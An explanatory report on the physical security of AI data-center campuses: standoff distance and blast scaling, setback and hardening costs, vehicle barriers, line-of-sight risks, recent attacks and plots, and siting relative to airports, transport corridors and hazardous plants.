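# Siting AI data centers for physical security: distance from threats and what it costs

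## What is standoff distance, and what does it protect in an AI data center?

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of the specialised chips that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest ones, treats buildings as one data center if they share an operator or hardware owner and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart. An AI campus is the data center together with the power, cooling and network equipment its chips need.

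A campus's location affects how well it can withstand a fire next door, a truck bomb, a burglary or a missile strike. Walls, guards and spare equipment help against some of these dangers, and an owner can add most of them later. Land is harder to add, because once neighbours have built up to the fence, an owner who wants another 50 metres has to buy them out.

The largest AI campuses now need as much electricity as a city. San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene with about 824. Epoch expects about four in five of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest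 campus under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Such sites cost tens of billions of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, so developers have little time to reconsider the location.

### Four terms from protective design

Standoff distance is the distance between an asset and the nearest point from which a given threat can act on it. The term comes from protection against bombs, and the US Department of Defense's *DoD Minimum Antiterrorism Standards for Buildings* (2018) still defines it as the distance kept between a building and the place where an explosive might go off. In the August 1998 attack on the US embassy in Dar es Salaam, a water tanker happened to be blocking the gate, so the bomber detonated a truck bomb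 at a standoff distance of about 35 feet (11 metres) from the outer wall of the main building. The bomb killed 12 people and wrecked the building, but the building did not collapse and nobody inside it died. FEMA (2020), the US emergency management agency, credits the distance with preventing a major collapse. The official review attributed the survival of the people inside partly to the strength of the structure and partly to luck.

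Setback is the strip of land that an owner keeps clear between a building and the site boundary or the nearest road. At Dar es Salaam the perimeter wall provided between 25 and 75 feet (8 to 23 metres), although the State Department required 100. FEMA uses "setback" and "standoff" as synonyms, but the distinction is useful because setback is a measurement on a site plan, while standoff depends on the attacker. A lawn 50 metres wide keeps a truck 50 metres away only if something stops the truck at the edge. FEMA reports the State Department's view that there is no setback without an effective barrier against ramming. Open ground also lets guards see intruders. The Department of Defense describes clear zones along a perimeter that are kept free of anything taller than 8 inches (20 centimetres) that could hide an intruder.

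How much distance is enough depends on the attack the owner is planning for. A design basis threat is a description, set in advance, of the attack a site must withstand. American nuclear power plants are the standard example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out the threats in a regulation, and the plants must have defences against them. Most of the analysis behind the threats is not public, as the NRC's *Threat Assessment* explains. A design basis threat can also cover insiders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* includes their capabilities.

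A design basis threat can also be wrong. In 1996 American forces in Saudi Arabia were living in Khobar Towers, a housing complex about 80 feet (24 metres) from the road. After a bombing in Riyadh the year before, senior officials had concluded that nobody could smuggle in a bomb larger than the one used there, about 220 pounds of TNT equivalent. The truck bomb that exploded at the Khobar Towers fence in June was equivalent to about 20,000 pounds, roughly 90 times as much, and killed 20 people. FEMA concluded from the case that past attacks are a poor guide to the size of the next one. This is also a problem for an AI campus, which will run for decades on land chosen this year.

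Hardening means strengthening a building or its equipment to survive an attack at a given distance, for example by fitting blast-resistant glass in a strong frame. Hardening and distance can partly replace each other. FEMA notes that an owner with generous standoff may be able to do without special glass, extra reinforcement in the lower columns and measures against collapse. An owner without enough land has to pay for this hardening. No owner buys enough of either to stop every attack, and the Department of Defense says that fully protecting every building against every threat would cost too much.

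FEMA scores risk by multiplying three ratings, each from 1 to 10, for the likelihood of the threat, the value of the asset and the asset's vulnerability. Standoff distance can lower the vulnerability rating. In a sample assessment of one building, which uses illustrative numbers, the data center has a value of 8. A vehicle bomb rates 3 for likelihood and 9 for vulnerability, for a score of 216. FEMA counts 176 or more as high risk, though it advises against using the scores as absolute thresholds. If more land lowered the vulnerability to 4, the score would fall to 96, a medium risk. The same data center scores 360 for cyber attack, and more land would not lower that score.

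### What stands on a campus

Electricity reaches a campus substation at high voltage, and transformers step it down to a level the buildings can use. Batteries and backup generators take over when the grid fails, and tanks on the site hold fuel for the generators. The chips in the computer halls turn nearly all of their power into heat, which pipes or ducts carry to a cooling plant. Optical fibre enters through underground ducts and access pits and connects the halls to the outside world. Security Magazine compares large campuses to self-contained cities, with all of this equipment spread over a wide area, and points out that damage to equipment outside the halls can stop the servers inside.

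Much of this equipment has to stand outdoors. Cooling units release heat into the open air, and a campus running at a gigawatt has to shed about a gigawatt of heat. Generators need fresh air and somewhere to send their exhaust. Large transformers run hot and often contain flammable oil, so engineers put them in open yards at some distance from the halls. They keep fuel tanks apart for the same reason. The cooling equipment is exposed enough that Epoch AI can sometimes estimate a site's computing power from satellite images of it.

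FEMA measures standoff to the nearest element that needs protection, so the wall of the computer hall is often the wrong place to measure from. If a hall is 150 metres inside the fence and a row of cooling units sits halfway between them, the campus has 75 metres of standoff against any threat that can damage a cooling unit from the fence.

The published guidance also fits an AI campus poorly because the Department of Defense wrote its minimum standards to save people, above all from collapsing structures and flying glass. It covers threats to other assets in a separate manual. To count as an "inhabited building", a building must have at least 11 people and more than one person per 40 square metres, so a server hall with a few technicians probably wouldn't qualify. A distance that protects an office worker from serious injury may not keep a transformer running, so owners can't rely on these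 standards to decide how far away threats must be kept from equipment.

Britain's official guidance for data center owners, *Data Centre Security*, deals more directly with the equipment. It recommends that owners show that communications enter the site by physically separate routes, that the site has diverse power supplies and backup, and that the generators and the electrical, battery and mechanical rooms are protected against attack and sabotage. It also highlights cable pit covers, which owners often overlook. The guidance does not show how many AI campuses follow these recommendations.

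Setback does not protect infrastructure that a campus depends on but its owner could not fence in, such as a power line 30 kilometres away. Dave Wulf, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, says an attack on a water system, the grid or a substation could take an AI data center down.

### The dangers that location can change

Distance also protects a data center from accidents. A derailed train, a crashed aircraft or an explosion at a chemical plant harms a data center only if it happens close enough. Area Development's *Data Centers* (2011), a trade guide to site selection, advised companies to check for highways, train lines and flight paths before buying land. Accidents can also start on site, so the spacing between an owner's buildings matters too. In March 2021, a fire at the French cloud company OVHcloud's campus in Strasbourg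 destroyed one of its four data centers and damaged another.

Ground attack means deliberate violence by people who arrive on foot or by vehicle, with explosives, firearms or tools. Intrusion and spying also require someone to get in, but the attacker hopes to go unnoticed. Against forcible attack, the British guidance advises owners to deter, detect and delay, so that guards can arrive before any loss occurs. Against espionage, it recommends placing barriers, access control and detection as close to the asset as possible. A wide strip of land is well suited to countering forcible attack, because crossing it takes time and exposes the attacker to view, but it does much less against a spy with a valid badge.

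A fence offers almost no protection against attack from the air, as the drone strikes on data centers in 2026 showed. The risk depends on how far a weapon can fly and who is willing to launch it.

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) rates disruption by destructive cyber attack or physical attack as less likely than attempts to acquire or degrade data. By that assessment, standoff distance protects against the less likely kind of threat. The assessment covers data centers in Britain generally, so a campus within reach of a hostile state's drones would need its own.

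### Metres, kilometres and hundreds of kilometres

These dangers operate over very different distances, and much confusion about "remote" sites comes from mixing them up.

Inside the fence and just beyond it, protection depends on distances measured in metres. Most published guidance on standoff covers this scale, which includes setback, vehicle barriers and the spacing of buildings. The owner controls these distances by buying land and arranging what stands on it. The Department of Defense's minimum for a new building is only 50 feet (15 metres) in total, counting the clear zones on both sides of the perimeter, and is not based on any particular threat to the building.

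At a scale of kilometres, standoff depends on the site's neighbours. These include airports, railways, motorways and plants that store dangerous chemicals, as well as the police station and the fire brigade. The owner can choose the neighbours only when buying the site, and has limited influence over who arrives later. Moving away from all of them tends to lengthen the response time, which is the time from an alarm to the arrival of guards or police able to stop an attacker.

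At the scale of hundreds of kilometres, standoff is the distance between a campus and a hostile state. The owner can control it only by choosing the region or country in which to build. A campus can have good standoff at one scale and poor standoff at another. For example, a desert site with a kilometre of empty land on every side has excellent setback, but that land doesn't protect it from an enemy's missiles if it is within their range.

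### Why an AI campus can go almost anywhere

Companies use AI campuses for training and inference. Training builds a model by running it on data, and can occupy a large number of chips for weeks or months. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. Latency, the delay before data sent over a network arrives or is answered, affects the two differently. A training site can be far from users because nobody outside the campus waits for each step of the run. The chips do have to exchange data quickly, which is one reason to put so many in one place. Inference users do wait for a response, but a model may take seconds to write a long answer, and a slightly longer journey over the network adds little to that.

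Ordinary cloud data centers have less choice of location. They were built close to customers and network hubs because banks, shops and games need fast replies. ASHRAE's *Site Planning*, from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, reports that AI has made access to large amounts of reliable power often more important than closeness to customers, and that developers in Texas now put power and large parcels of land ahead of being near a city.

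In principle, the owner of an AI campus has more freedom to choose its distance from threats than the owner of a city data center, but owners may not use that freedom for security. ASHRAE recommends thirteen practices for choosing a site, covering topics including power, water, weather, permits and taxes, but none covers protection from attack. Physical security appears only in a note on a standard for further reading.

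The same campuses may also be more attractive to an attacker, partly because they hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Someone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice the theft. This attracts spies, including those of capable states, which is why RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a Security Level 5 meant to stop them. The campuses also concentrate computing capacity. Epoch AI has found that the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and a larger site makes it easier to train a more capable model. An attacker who wants to slow a company's or country's AI progress therefore has a few very large sites to consider as targets. Cloud companies, by contrast, commonly spread a service over several availability zones, which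 are data centers with their own power and network, set apart so that they do not fail together.

An attacker who wants public disruption might do better with an ordinary cloud region than an AI campus. If a training run stops, the company loses time and money, but hospitals and payment systems keep working. The contrast is less clear in practice because many AI campuses also serve users. There is little public evidence that attackers prefer AI campuses, and for now the argument that they do rests mostly on what the campuses contain.

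## How much does distance reduce the harm from a vehicle bomb or a gunman?

Distance protects well against a vehicle bomb, because blast pressure falls steeply with distance. It protects much less against a rifle, because a bullet can still damage equipment after crossing any strip of land an owner is likely to buy. Protection also depends on what stands on the land, such as a barrier that stops a truck or a bank of earth that stops a bullet.

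### How blast pressure falls with distance

Engineers compare explosions by their scaled distance, Z:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

The peak pressure from an explosion depends on the scaled distance, Z = R/W^(1/3). R is the standoff distance from the centre of the charge to the part of the building that needs protection, and W is the weight of TNT that would have the same effect as the charge. Explosions with the same Z produce the same peak pressure. If a charge is eight times as heavy, the cube root of its weight doubles, so the same pressure occurs at twice the distance. A charge a thousand times as heavy needs ten times the distance.

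The cube root comes from geometry. A charge that weighs eight times as much is twice as large in every direction, and it produces the same blast at double the scale. At twice the distance, the peak pressure on a wall is the same but the blast lasts twice as long. A wall that barely survives the smaller bomb may fail under the larger one at the same Z, so engineers have to check the duration as well as the peak.

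In the Khobar Towers bombing, the housing was 80 feet from the road. For the 220-pound bomb that planners expected, that gave a scaled distance of about 13, in feet and pounds. The actual bomb was 20,000 pounds, which reduced the scaled distance to just under 3. Keeping it at 13 would have taken about 360 feet (110 metres), or four and a half times the distance for ninety times the explosive. FEMA's *Site and Urban Design for Security* (2007) cites studies of the attack that found that a similar distance, 400 feet (122 metres), would have significantly limited the damage and reduced the casualties.

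FEMA's rule of thumb is that doubling the distance from a bomb divides the blast load by 3 to 8, with the smaller reductions at close range. The first metres of setback still help most, because doubling a short distance takes little land. Moving a barrier from 5 metres to 10 cuts the load by about two-thirds or more, while moving it from 50 to 55 cuts it by roughly 15 to 25 percent.

Some kinds of bomb damage reach much further than others. For a 500-pound bomb, FEMA puts the threshold for concrete column failure at 30 feet (9 metres), but ordinary glass can still cause severe wounds at 500 feet (152 metres). For a 5,000-pound bomb, the distances are 60 feet and more than 1,000 feet. FEMA warns designers not to work from these generic figures, but they suggest that a computer hall without windows needs less standoff than an office block of the same construction, at least for the people inside.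 The figures don't cover the cooling units and transformers in the yard.

### Setback or stronger walls

Hardening a building costs more the closer it is to the road, according to FEMA, but some measures cost the same at any distance. Strengthening the lobby, mailroom and loading dock is one of these, and it costs little compared with the whole project. The same is true of designing the frame so that the loss of one column doesn't bring down the rest. Walls and windows become more expensive as the distance shrinks. Within about 50 feet (15 metres), the frame also needs heavier columns and beams, and the cost climbs steeply.

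Land and fencing, by contrast, cost more as setback increases, because each extra metre requires more ground and a longer perimeter. The combined cost of land, fencing and stronger structures is lowest at some intermediate distance. FEMA gives no general figure for that distance because it depends on the site and the type of construction. In 2007, FEMA found little published work comparing the price of land with the price of stronger structures.

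The cheapest distance isn't necessarily a safe one. Most federal criteria cap the blast pressure that walls and windows have to withstand. Once a building is close enough to the road to reach that cap, moving it closer increases the danger but not the cost of its walls.

How strong the walls need to be also depends on what should still work after an attack. The Department of Defense grades buildings by level of protection. At the "low" level, most people in the damaged area suffer minor to moderate injuries and deaths are unlikely, but the building is beyond economic repair. At "medium", the space is usable after cleaning and repairs, and only at "high" can the building operate immediately. If an AI campus uses the distance listed for "low" protection, its staff could survive an attack but its computer hall might have to be demolished.

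### What the government manuals prescribe

The Department of Defense used to require minimum distances from buildings to roads and parking, based on the weight of the expected bomb, the level of protection and the type of wall. A 2018 revision "effectively eliminated" these standoff distances apart from a small clear zone at the perimeter, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers in *Revisions to Antiterrorism Criteria for Buildings* (2019). The Corps also announced the withdrawal of a separate, restricted volume of distances. It wanted designers to apply the new rules immediately because they would save significant money.

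As amended in May 2024, the standards still require only a short distance between buildings and the perimeter (15 metres at most), and a strip of up to 10 metres around each building with nowhere to hide a package 15 centimetres across. The Department of Defense describes these minimums as protection against the side effects of an explosion aimed at another facility nearby, so a campus that expects to be the target can't assume that meeting them is enough.

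The older method remains in an appendix of best practices, for projects where planners have settled on a design basis threat and a level of protection. Beyond a certain distance, which depends on the bomb and the wall, ordinary construction is enough and no blast analysis is needed. Closer in, an engineer must analyse the building and strengthen it as needed. However strong its walls, no new building should stand at a scaled distance below 3 in feet and pounds (about 1.19 in metres and kilograms). That is about 12 metres for a charge equivalent to 1,000 kilograms of TNT, and about 24 metres for 8,000 kilograms. This minimum is for heavily strengthened buildings. Khobar Towers stood at almost exactly this scaled distance from the bomb that damaged it.

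The Department has separate criteria for its own data-processing centers in *Command, Control, Computers, Communications, Cyber-Defense, Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (C5ISR) Facilities* (2024). They focus mainly on redundancy. Each facility is graded from 1 to 4, with more spare power and cooling at the higher grades. Spare equipment also helps after a bombing, as long as the same bomb can't reach both the original and the spare.

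Civilian federal buildings in the United States follow the Interagency Security Committee's standard, *The Risk Management Process for Federal Facilities*, which starts from a risk assessment. The Department of Defense also applies this standard to space it leases outside its own property. FEMA's 2007 manual, which a federal library of building guidance still lists as the active edition, is also based on risk. FEMA says the minimum distance for each building depends on the expected bomb, the protection required, the construction and the site.

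British guidance sets no fixed distance for data centers. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) says that securing a data center is no different from securing any other sensitive site, and advises owners to layer their protections based on their own assessment. It also says that security at sites serving outside customers should meet those customers' expectations. An AI company renting space could therefore ask for more standoff before it signs, but the building may already have been built by then.

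None of the American manuals requires a private company to keep a particular distance around an AI campus on its own land. FEMA's manual is explicitly voluntary. Even on bases, the military standards exempt private buildings under "enhanced use leases", which let outsiders develop spare military land, unless a building's purpose or location calls for extra protection.

### Why a large campus gets standoff cheaply

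Setback runs around the outside of a site, so a large site needs proportionally less extra land for it. Adding 100 metres of clear land on every side of a building 200 metres square makes the site 400 metres square, which quadruples its area. The same setback around a campus 1,000 metres square makes the site 1,200 metres square, which increases its area by only 44 percent.

| | No setback | 100 m setback | 200 m setback |
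|---|---|---|---|
| Building 200 m square | 4 hectares | 16 hectares | 36 hectares |
| Campus 1,000 m square | 100 hectares | 144 hectares | 196 hectares |

The campus still needs more land in total for the first 100 metres of setback, 44 hectares against 12 for the single building, but it has 25 times as much ground to protect. Its fence is three times as long, at 4.8 kilometres against 1.6. By the scaling law, doubling the setback to 200 metres would keep peak pressure at the campus edge the same for a charge eight times as heavy. This would bring the campus site to just under twice its original size. The single building would need nine times its original land for the same gain.

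The arithmetic holds only if the strip stays clear of cooling units and other essential equipment. Other features can safely go there, such as storm-water ponds, which a campus with many hectares of roof and paving is likely to need anyway. *Site and Layout Design Guidance*, a chapter from FEMA's older reference manual, notes that these ponds can also serve as vehicle barriers and blast setback.

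FEMA's *Perimeter Security Design* (2007) notes that on a large site, the barrier that stops vehicles can also run inside the property line rather than along it. An owner could put an ordinary fence at the property line and spend the money for heavy barriers on a shorter line around the halls and their equipment, as long as enough distance remains between the barriers and what they protect.

### Barriers and approach roads

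A car at 50 kilometres an hour crosses 100 metres in about 7 seconds. Guards can't do much in that time, and the police will be minutes away at best, so the barrier has to stop the car.

The Department of Defense plans separately for an attacker who parks a vehicle and leaves, and for one who drives it at the building. The first wants to avoid notice, so kerbs, planting and painted lines may be enough to keep the vehicle out of restricted areas. The Department's published distances assume only measures of this kind. A driver who doesn't expect to survive will ignore a kerb, and only a barrier strong enough to absorb the vehicle's energy will stop the vehicle. Standoff against this attacker is therefore measured from the last barrier that can do so, regardless of where the fence is. An owner has to decide in the design basis threat which attacker to plan for, since the cost of the perimeter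 depends heavily on the choice.

Road layout can make the barriers cheaper. A vehicle's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a truck at 80 kilometres an hour hits with about two and a half times the energy of the same truck at 50. The Department advises against long, straight approaches that lead directly to a building. A bend before the gate slows vehicles down, so a lighter barrier can stop them.

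Barriers can be banks of earth, ditches, water, heavy planters or fixed posts, with retractable posts or rising steel wedges where authorised vehicles have to pass. FEMA warns that many designs that performed well in simulation later failed crash tests. It also suggests that a developer who doesn't yet know the tenant can postpone part of the expense by putting in the pits and cable ducts during construction, then adding the barriers if the tenant needs them. This would suit AI campuses that developers build for others to occupy.

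Gates need to be as far from the data halls as fences do. For a parked vehicle bomb, the Department of Defense measures standoff from the checkpoint where guards check identification, because a truck might explode there during the check. If a campus is still adding halls while the first ones run, construction traffic may queue at the checkpoint for years. Placing it next to the first hall would remove much of the protection that the surrounding land provides.

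### Gunfire and line of sight

A bullet slows down in flight, but it can still damage a cooling unit from a few hundred metres away. A gunman needs a clear line to the target, so the width of the setback matters less for this threat than what someone could see from the road, the neighbouring fields and any higher ground. A site plan should show those views.

Open land can increase the risk from a gunman. The clear strip that helps guards notice an intruder also gives a person outside the fence an unbroken view of the equipment yard. Gunmen have damaged electrical substations without entering them, and some of the equipment on a data center campus is similar.

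A screen, such as a solid fence or a dense row of trees, hides equipment from a gunman, but bullets may go through it. A berm, or bank of earth, hides equipment and also stops bullets, and at the perimeter it can stop trucks. It helps less against the pressure from a large bomb because the blast wave bends over the top.

Screens and berms work best close to the equipment. If a hill 500 metres away rises 30 metres above the top of a transformer, a screen 20 metres in front of the transformer has to be about 1.2 metres taller than the transformer to block the view from the hilltop. A screen 100 metres in front would have to be 6 metres taller. Cooling units need a free flow of air, which a solid wall right beside them would obstruct, so an owner may have to use louvres, or leave a gap and build higher.

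The general manuals on standoff cover guns in less detail than bombs. The Department of Defense covers direct-fire weapons in a separate manual, and its minimum standards mention only that master plans for bases can take vantage points into account. In FEMA's sample risk assessment, the data center scores 128 for an attack by a single gunman, well below its score for a vehicle bomb, because FEMA rates its vulnerability to the gunman at only 4. But walls hide most of that data center, which is inside an ordinary building. A campus with rows of outdoor equipment would probably deserve a higher vulnerability rating.

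### Attacks and plots since 2020

The clearest case of a bomb beside a communications building is the Nashville bombing on Christmas Day 2020. A man detonated explosives in a camper van parked on the street in front of an AT&T building that handled much of the region's telephone and internet traffic. The explosion injured eight people.

The building withstood the blast, and its equipment kept working on batteries, according to the FirstNet Authority, which oversees a national network for emergency services. But mains power was off, fire and water had disabled the backup generators, and the batteries ran out about six hours after the explosion. *Communications Dependencies Case Study* (2022), from CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, reports that the failure disrupted about 170 emergency call centers, some as far away as Kentucky and Alabama, and that phone and internet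 outages reached Atlanta. Technicians couldn't go in at first because the building was a crime scene, and later the fire started again. Commercial service was back within three days, but the last call centers took a week to recover.

More distance would probably have prevented the fire. It might not have saved the power connection or the two water mains whose failure flooded the building, if those lines ran close to the van. A building on a city street also has no room to add distance. CISA's recommendations are mostly about backup, including spreading generators around a property, protecting them from flooding and using more than one communications provider. For an AI campus, the case suggests measuring standoff to the generators and power connections as carefully as to the data halls.

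AT&T may not have been the target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the FBI found no indication that the company had anything to do with the choice of location, and the lead agent later told WSMV4, a Nashville television station, that the bomber had personal and professional ties to the street. If AT&T was not the target, the telephone building was damaged because of where it stood, and a site on its own plot outside the centre would have avoided the attack even without barriers.

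The 2021 plot in Virginia targeted a data center from the start. A Texas man told an informant in January that he planned to blow up an Amazon facility, and later wrote that he hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet". According to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, the informant introduced him to an FBI employee posing as an explosives supplier. Agents arrested him in April after he loaded inert devices into his car. He pleaded guilty and received 10 years in prison.

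He never got near the building, so setback played no part in stopping him. If the explosives had been real and there had been no informant, a barrier far from the walls could have reduced the damage considerably. His larger hope was unrealistic at any distance, because cloud companies spread their services over several availability zones.

The best-documented ground incidents of 2026 targeted people connected with AI and data centers, not the data centers themselves. On 6 April, an Indianapolis councillor who had voted for a data center found that someone had fired 13 rounds into his home and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026). Four days later, prosecutors say, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He also tried to set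 fire to a related business, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). In September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against local officials and arrests at public meetings.

Land around a campus would have changed nothing in these cases, and it might even move the danger elsewhere. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political violence researcher quoted in the Miami Herald, argues that attackers turn to easier targets as executives and corporate sites become better protected. Local officials have no bodyguards, and their home addresses are public. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* extends the argument to substations, power lines and cooling systems. It also cautions that the two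 April incidents don't establish a unified movement, and that the research behind the argument is theoretical and doesn't forecast how often such violence will occur. If the argument is right, an owner who spends everything on protecting the halls and leaves the cooling yard near the fence would mostly divert attackers to the cooling yard.

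## How far should a data center be from airports, roads, railways and hazardous plants?

The Uptime Institute's *Data Center Site Infrastructure Tier Standard* (2010) gives the most specific public distances. Uptime, a company that certifies data centers, grades a site as higher risk if it is within 3 miles (4.8 kilometres) of an active runway or 1 mile (1.6 kilometres) of a transport corridor, such as a motorway or a main railway line. Neither distance is a ban, and many data centers are closer. For aircraft, an owner can instead calculate the risk from the number and type of flights, the size of the campus and its distance from the runway.

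### What the standards specify

Uptime grades man-made hazards as follows:

| Neighbour | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Airport or military airfield | Less than 3 miles from any active runway, or inside a strip 1 mile by 5 miles extending from the runway | More than 3 miles away and outside the strip |
| Transport corridor | Less than 1 mile | Between 1 and 5 miles |
| Adjacent property | Chemical plant, fireworks factory | Office building, undeveloped land |

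Uptime gives no distance for hazardous plants, only examples of good and bad neighbours. The same grades apply to all four Tiers, which run from Tier I, with basic equipment, to Tier IV, where the data center keeps running if any one piece of equipment fails.

Location also affects the Gold, Silver or Bronze rating that Uptime gives for how well a site can sustain its operations. Gold and Silver require low location risks, while Bronze allows "manageable" ones. A Tier IV data center built since 2013 automatically drops one level if it is in an active volcanic area or on land with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year. Being next to an airport carries no such penalty. Uptime attributes about 70 percent of reported outages to human error, and it ranks location behind management and the building in its effect on operations. The standard doesn't cover security, so its distances concern accidents.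 Those distances date from 2010, so an owner should check them against the current edition.

The other main standards are behind paywalls. TIA-942, from the US Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), includes site location in its minimum requirements, but TIA's public description gives no distances. TIA (2024) describes four resilience ratings, so the distances may vary with the rating an owner wants. The standard is now in revision C, and distances quoted second-hand may come from an earlier revision.

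BICSI, an association for people who design cabling and data centers, covers site hazards in its 575-page standard, BICSI 002-2024. The standard costs non-members $525, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Updated BICSI Data Center Standard Prescribes Design and Implementation Best Practices* (2024). The only publicly available distance is from a much earlier draft. In *Planning your data center from scratch*, Ballast (2007), who was BICSI's standards representative, described a preference for access roads within 2 to 10 miles (3 to 16 kilometres) of a freeway or other major road. Ballast added that the building and its fuel tanks need not be near the road, and told readers to imagine a tanker exploding in front of them. The distance was a recommendation, and the 2024 edition may differ.

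The international standard ISO/IEC 22237-2:2024 separates requirements, which a data center must meet to conform, from recommendations. Its environmental risk analysis covers "adjacencies", meaning the human-made surroundings (ISO/IEC, 2024). The free sample ends before the clauses on location, so readers have to buy the standard to see whether those clauses give distances. The European EN 50600 series, from which the international series developed, is not free either.

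Someone who bought all these documents might still not get a complete answer. The Department of Defense told its planners in December 2024 that the Uptime, TIA and BICSI standards describe several ways to build a resilient facility but do not always give criteria complete enough for consistent designs.

### What a neighbour can do to a data center

Aircraft accidents rarely kill people on the ground. From 2020 to 2024, airliner accidents killed an average of 2.2 people on the ground a year worldwide, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). But in June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed soon after taking off from Ahmedabad and killed 19 people on the ground. Uptime's strip beyond the end of the runway covers land that aircraft fly over at low altitude.

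Roads and railways are dangerous mainly because of their cargo. A distance of a mile makes most sense as protection from toxic gas and smoke, which the wind can carry a long way. Blast from a single truck would not justify a mile on its own, because that is 67 times the Department of Defense's minimum of 24 metres between an 8,000-kilogram charge and a heavily strengthened building.

How far a toxic cloud remains dangerous depends on the weather. Halving the assumed wind speed from 2 metres per second to 1 roughly doubles the calculated dose downwind, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of DOE Standard 3014* (2019). The Board, an independent US agency that oversees nuclear weapons facilities, was discussing radioactive releases, but a chemical cloud is also less diluted in a light wind. A site that is usually upwind of a chemical plant may be safer than one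 that is further away but usually downwind.

Smoke and pollution can damage equipment without harming anyone. Cisco Press' *Choosing an Optimal Location for Your Data Center* (2005) warns that even a little smoke can clog sensitive server parts and make them fail later, and that dust and industrial by-products can cause overheating or short circuits. Oracle's *General Site Selection Criteria* reports that chemicals used on fields have caused hardware failures, so the "undeveloped land" in Uptime's lower-risk column is not always harmless if it is farmed. Filters can remove most of these contaminants, but they add cost. During a nearby fire, staff can also close the vents that bring in outside air, but cooling units in the yard still need air.

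Airports, railways and busy roads cause vibration. Airports and electric railways can also cause radio interference, and IBM's *Site selection* lists radar as another source. Interference falls with the square of the distance, so equipment 500 metres from a source receives a hundredth of what it would receive at 50 metres. On a large campus, an owner can probably solve this by placing the halls away from the side nearest the source.

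An evacuation order can interrupt a data center that has suffered no damage. A gas leak at a neighbouring plant could keep out the staff who refuel generators and repair faults, as the crime scene in Nashville kept out AT&T's technicians. For data centers in general, lost service can cost more than physical damage, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2022), which gives the example of a data center that processes billions of dollars of transactions a day. Before buying land, an owner should ask the emergency services which area they would evacuate.

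Building farther from these sites also has disadvantages. Optical fibre often follows railway tracks, and DrPeering's *Real Estate* reports that land near the tracks is often a key location for data centers.

### Calculating the chance of an aircraft crash

The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3014-96* (1996) contains a method for estimating how often an aircraft will hit a particular facility. It multiplies four factors:

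F = N × P × f × A

F is the expected number of crashes into the facility each year. N is the number of flights per year, and P is the chance that a flight crashes. The location factor, f, is the chance that a given crash falls within a particular square mile around the site. A is the effective target area in square miles.

Suppose an airport has 200,000 flights a year, each with a 4×10⁻⁷ chance of crashing. The site's location factor is 0.01 per square mile, and its target area is 0.05 square miles (13 hectares). These inputs are illustrative.

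200,000 × 4×10⁻⁷ × 0.01 × 0.05 = 4×10⁻⁵ per year

Multiplying the first two factors gives 0.08 crashes a year anywhere around the airport, or one every 12 or 13 years. One in a hundred of these crashes would fall in the site's square mile, and the target takes up a twentieth of that square mile. That works out to one crash into the site every 25,000 years, or about a 1 in 830 chance over 30 years of operation.

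The illustrative crash rate is consistent with the data in the Department of Energy's standard, which gives airliners a rate of 1.9×10⁻⁷ per takeoff and 2.8×10⁻⁷ per landing, or 4.7×10⁻⁷ for one of each at the same airport. A full calculation treats takeoffs and landings separately for each runway and type of aircraft, then adds the results.

Distance from the airport affects only the location factor. If moving the site reduced that factor from 0.01 to 0.001, the risk would fall to a tenth of what it was. The Department of Energy assumes that takeoffs and landings pose no risk past a certain distance. The type of airfield also matters. According to the Department of Energy, commercial landing crashes in the data behind the standard end about a mile from the centre of the runway, while military ones extend up to 10 miles beyond its end. Part of the difference comes from how analysts classified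 the crashes. Uptime uses the same 3-mile distance for both kinds of airfield.

A building's target area is larger than its footprint because an aircraft can skid into the building, or hit its upper part while descending towards the ground behind it. *A Method For Determining The Radially-Averaged Effective Impact Area* (Walker, 2018) calculates the target area for a light aircraft hitting a building 250 feet long, 75 feet wide and 30 feet high. The average was about 108,000 square feet (10,000 square metres), almost six times the building's footprint.

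A large campus is therefore more likely to suffer a crash than a single building in the same place. If equipment covered a square kilometre, its footprint alone would be nearly eight times the target area in the example. But a crash would probably destroy a smaller share of the campus, so it may be more useful to estimate the risk to each hall or substation that the campus cannot run without.

Moving away from an airport doesn't eliminate the risk, because aircraft also crash elsewhere. The Department of Energy gives an average of 2×10⁻⁴ light-aircraft crashes per square mile per year away from airports across the contiguous United States. The table applies this average to the example.

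| Case | Crashes per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| Example site, airport flights only | 4×10⁻⁵ | 25,000 years |
| Same airport, 1 square kilometre of equipment | 3×10⁻⁴ | 3,200 years |
| Example site, light aircraft away from airports only | 1×10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years |
| Level above which the Energy Department's method requires further analysis | 1×10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 years |

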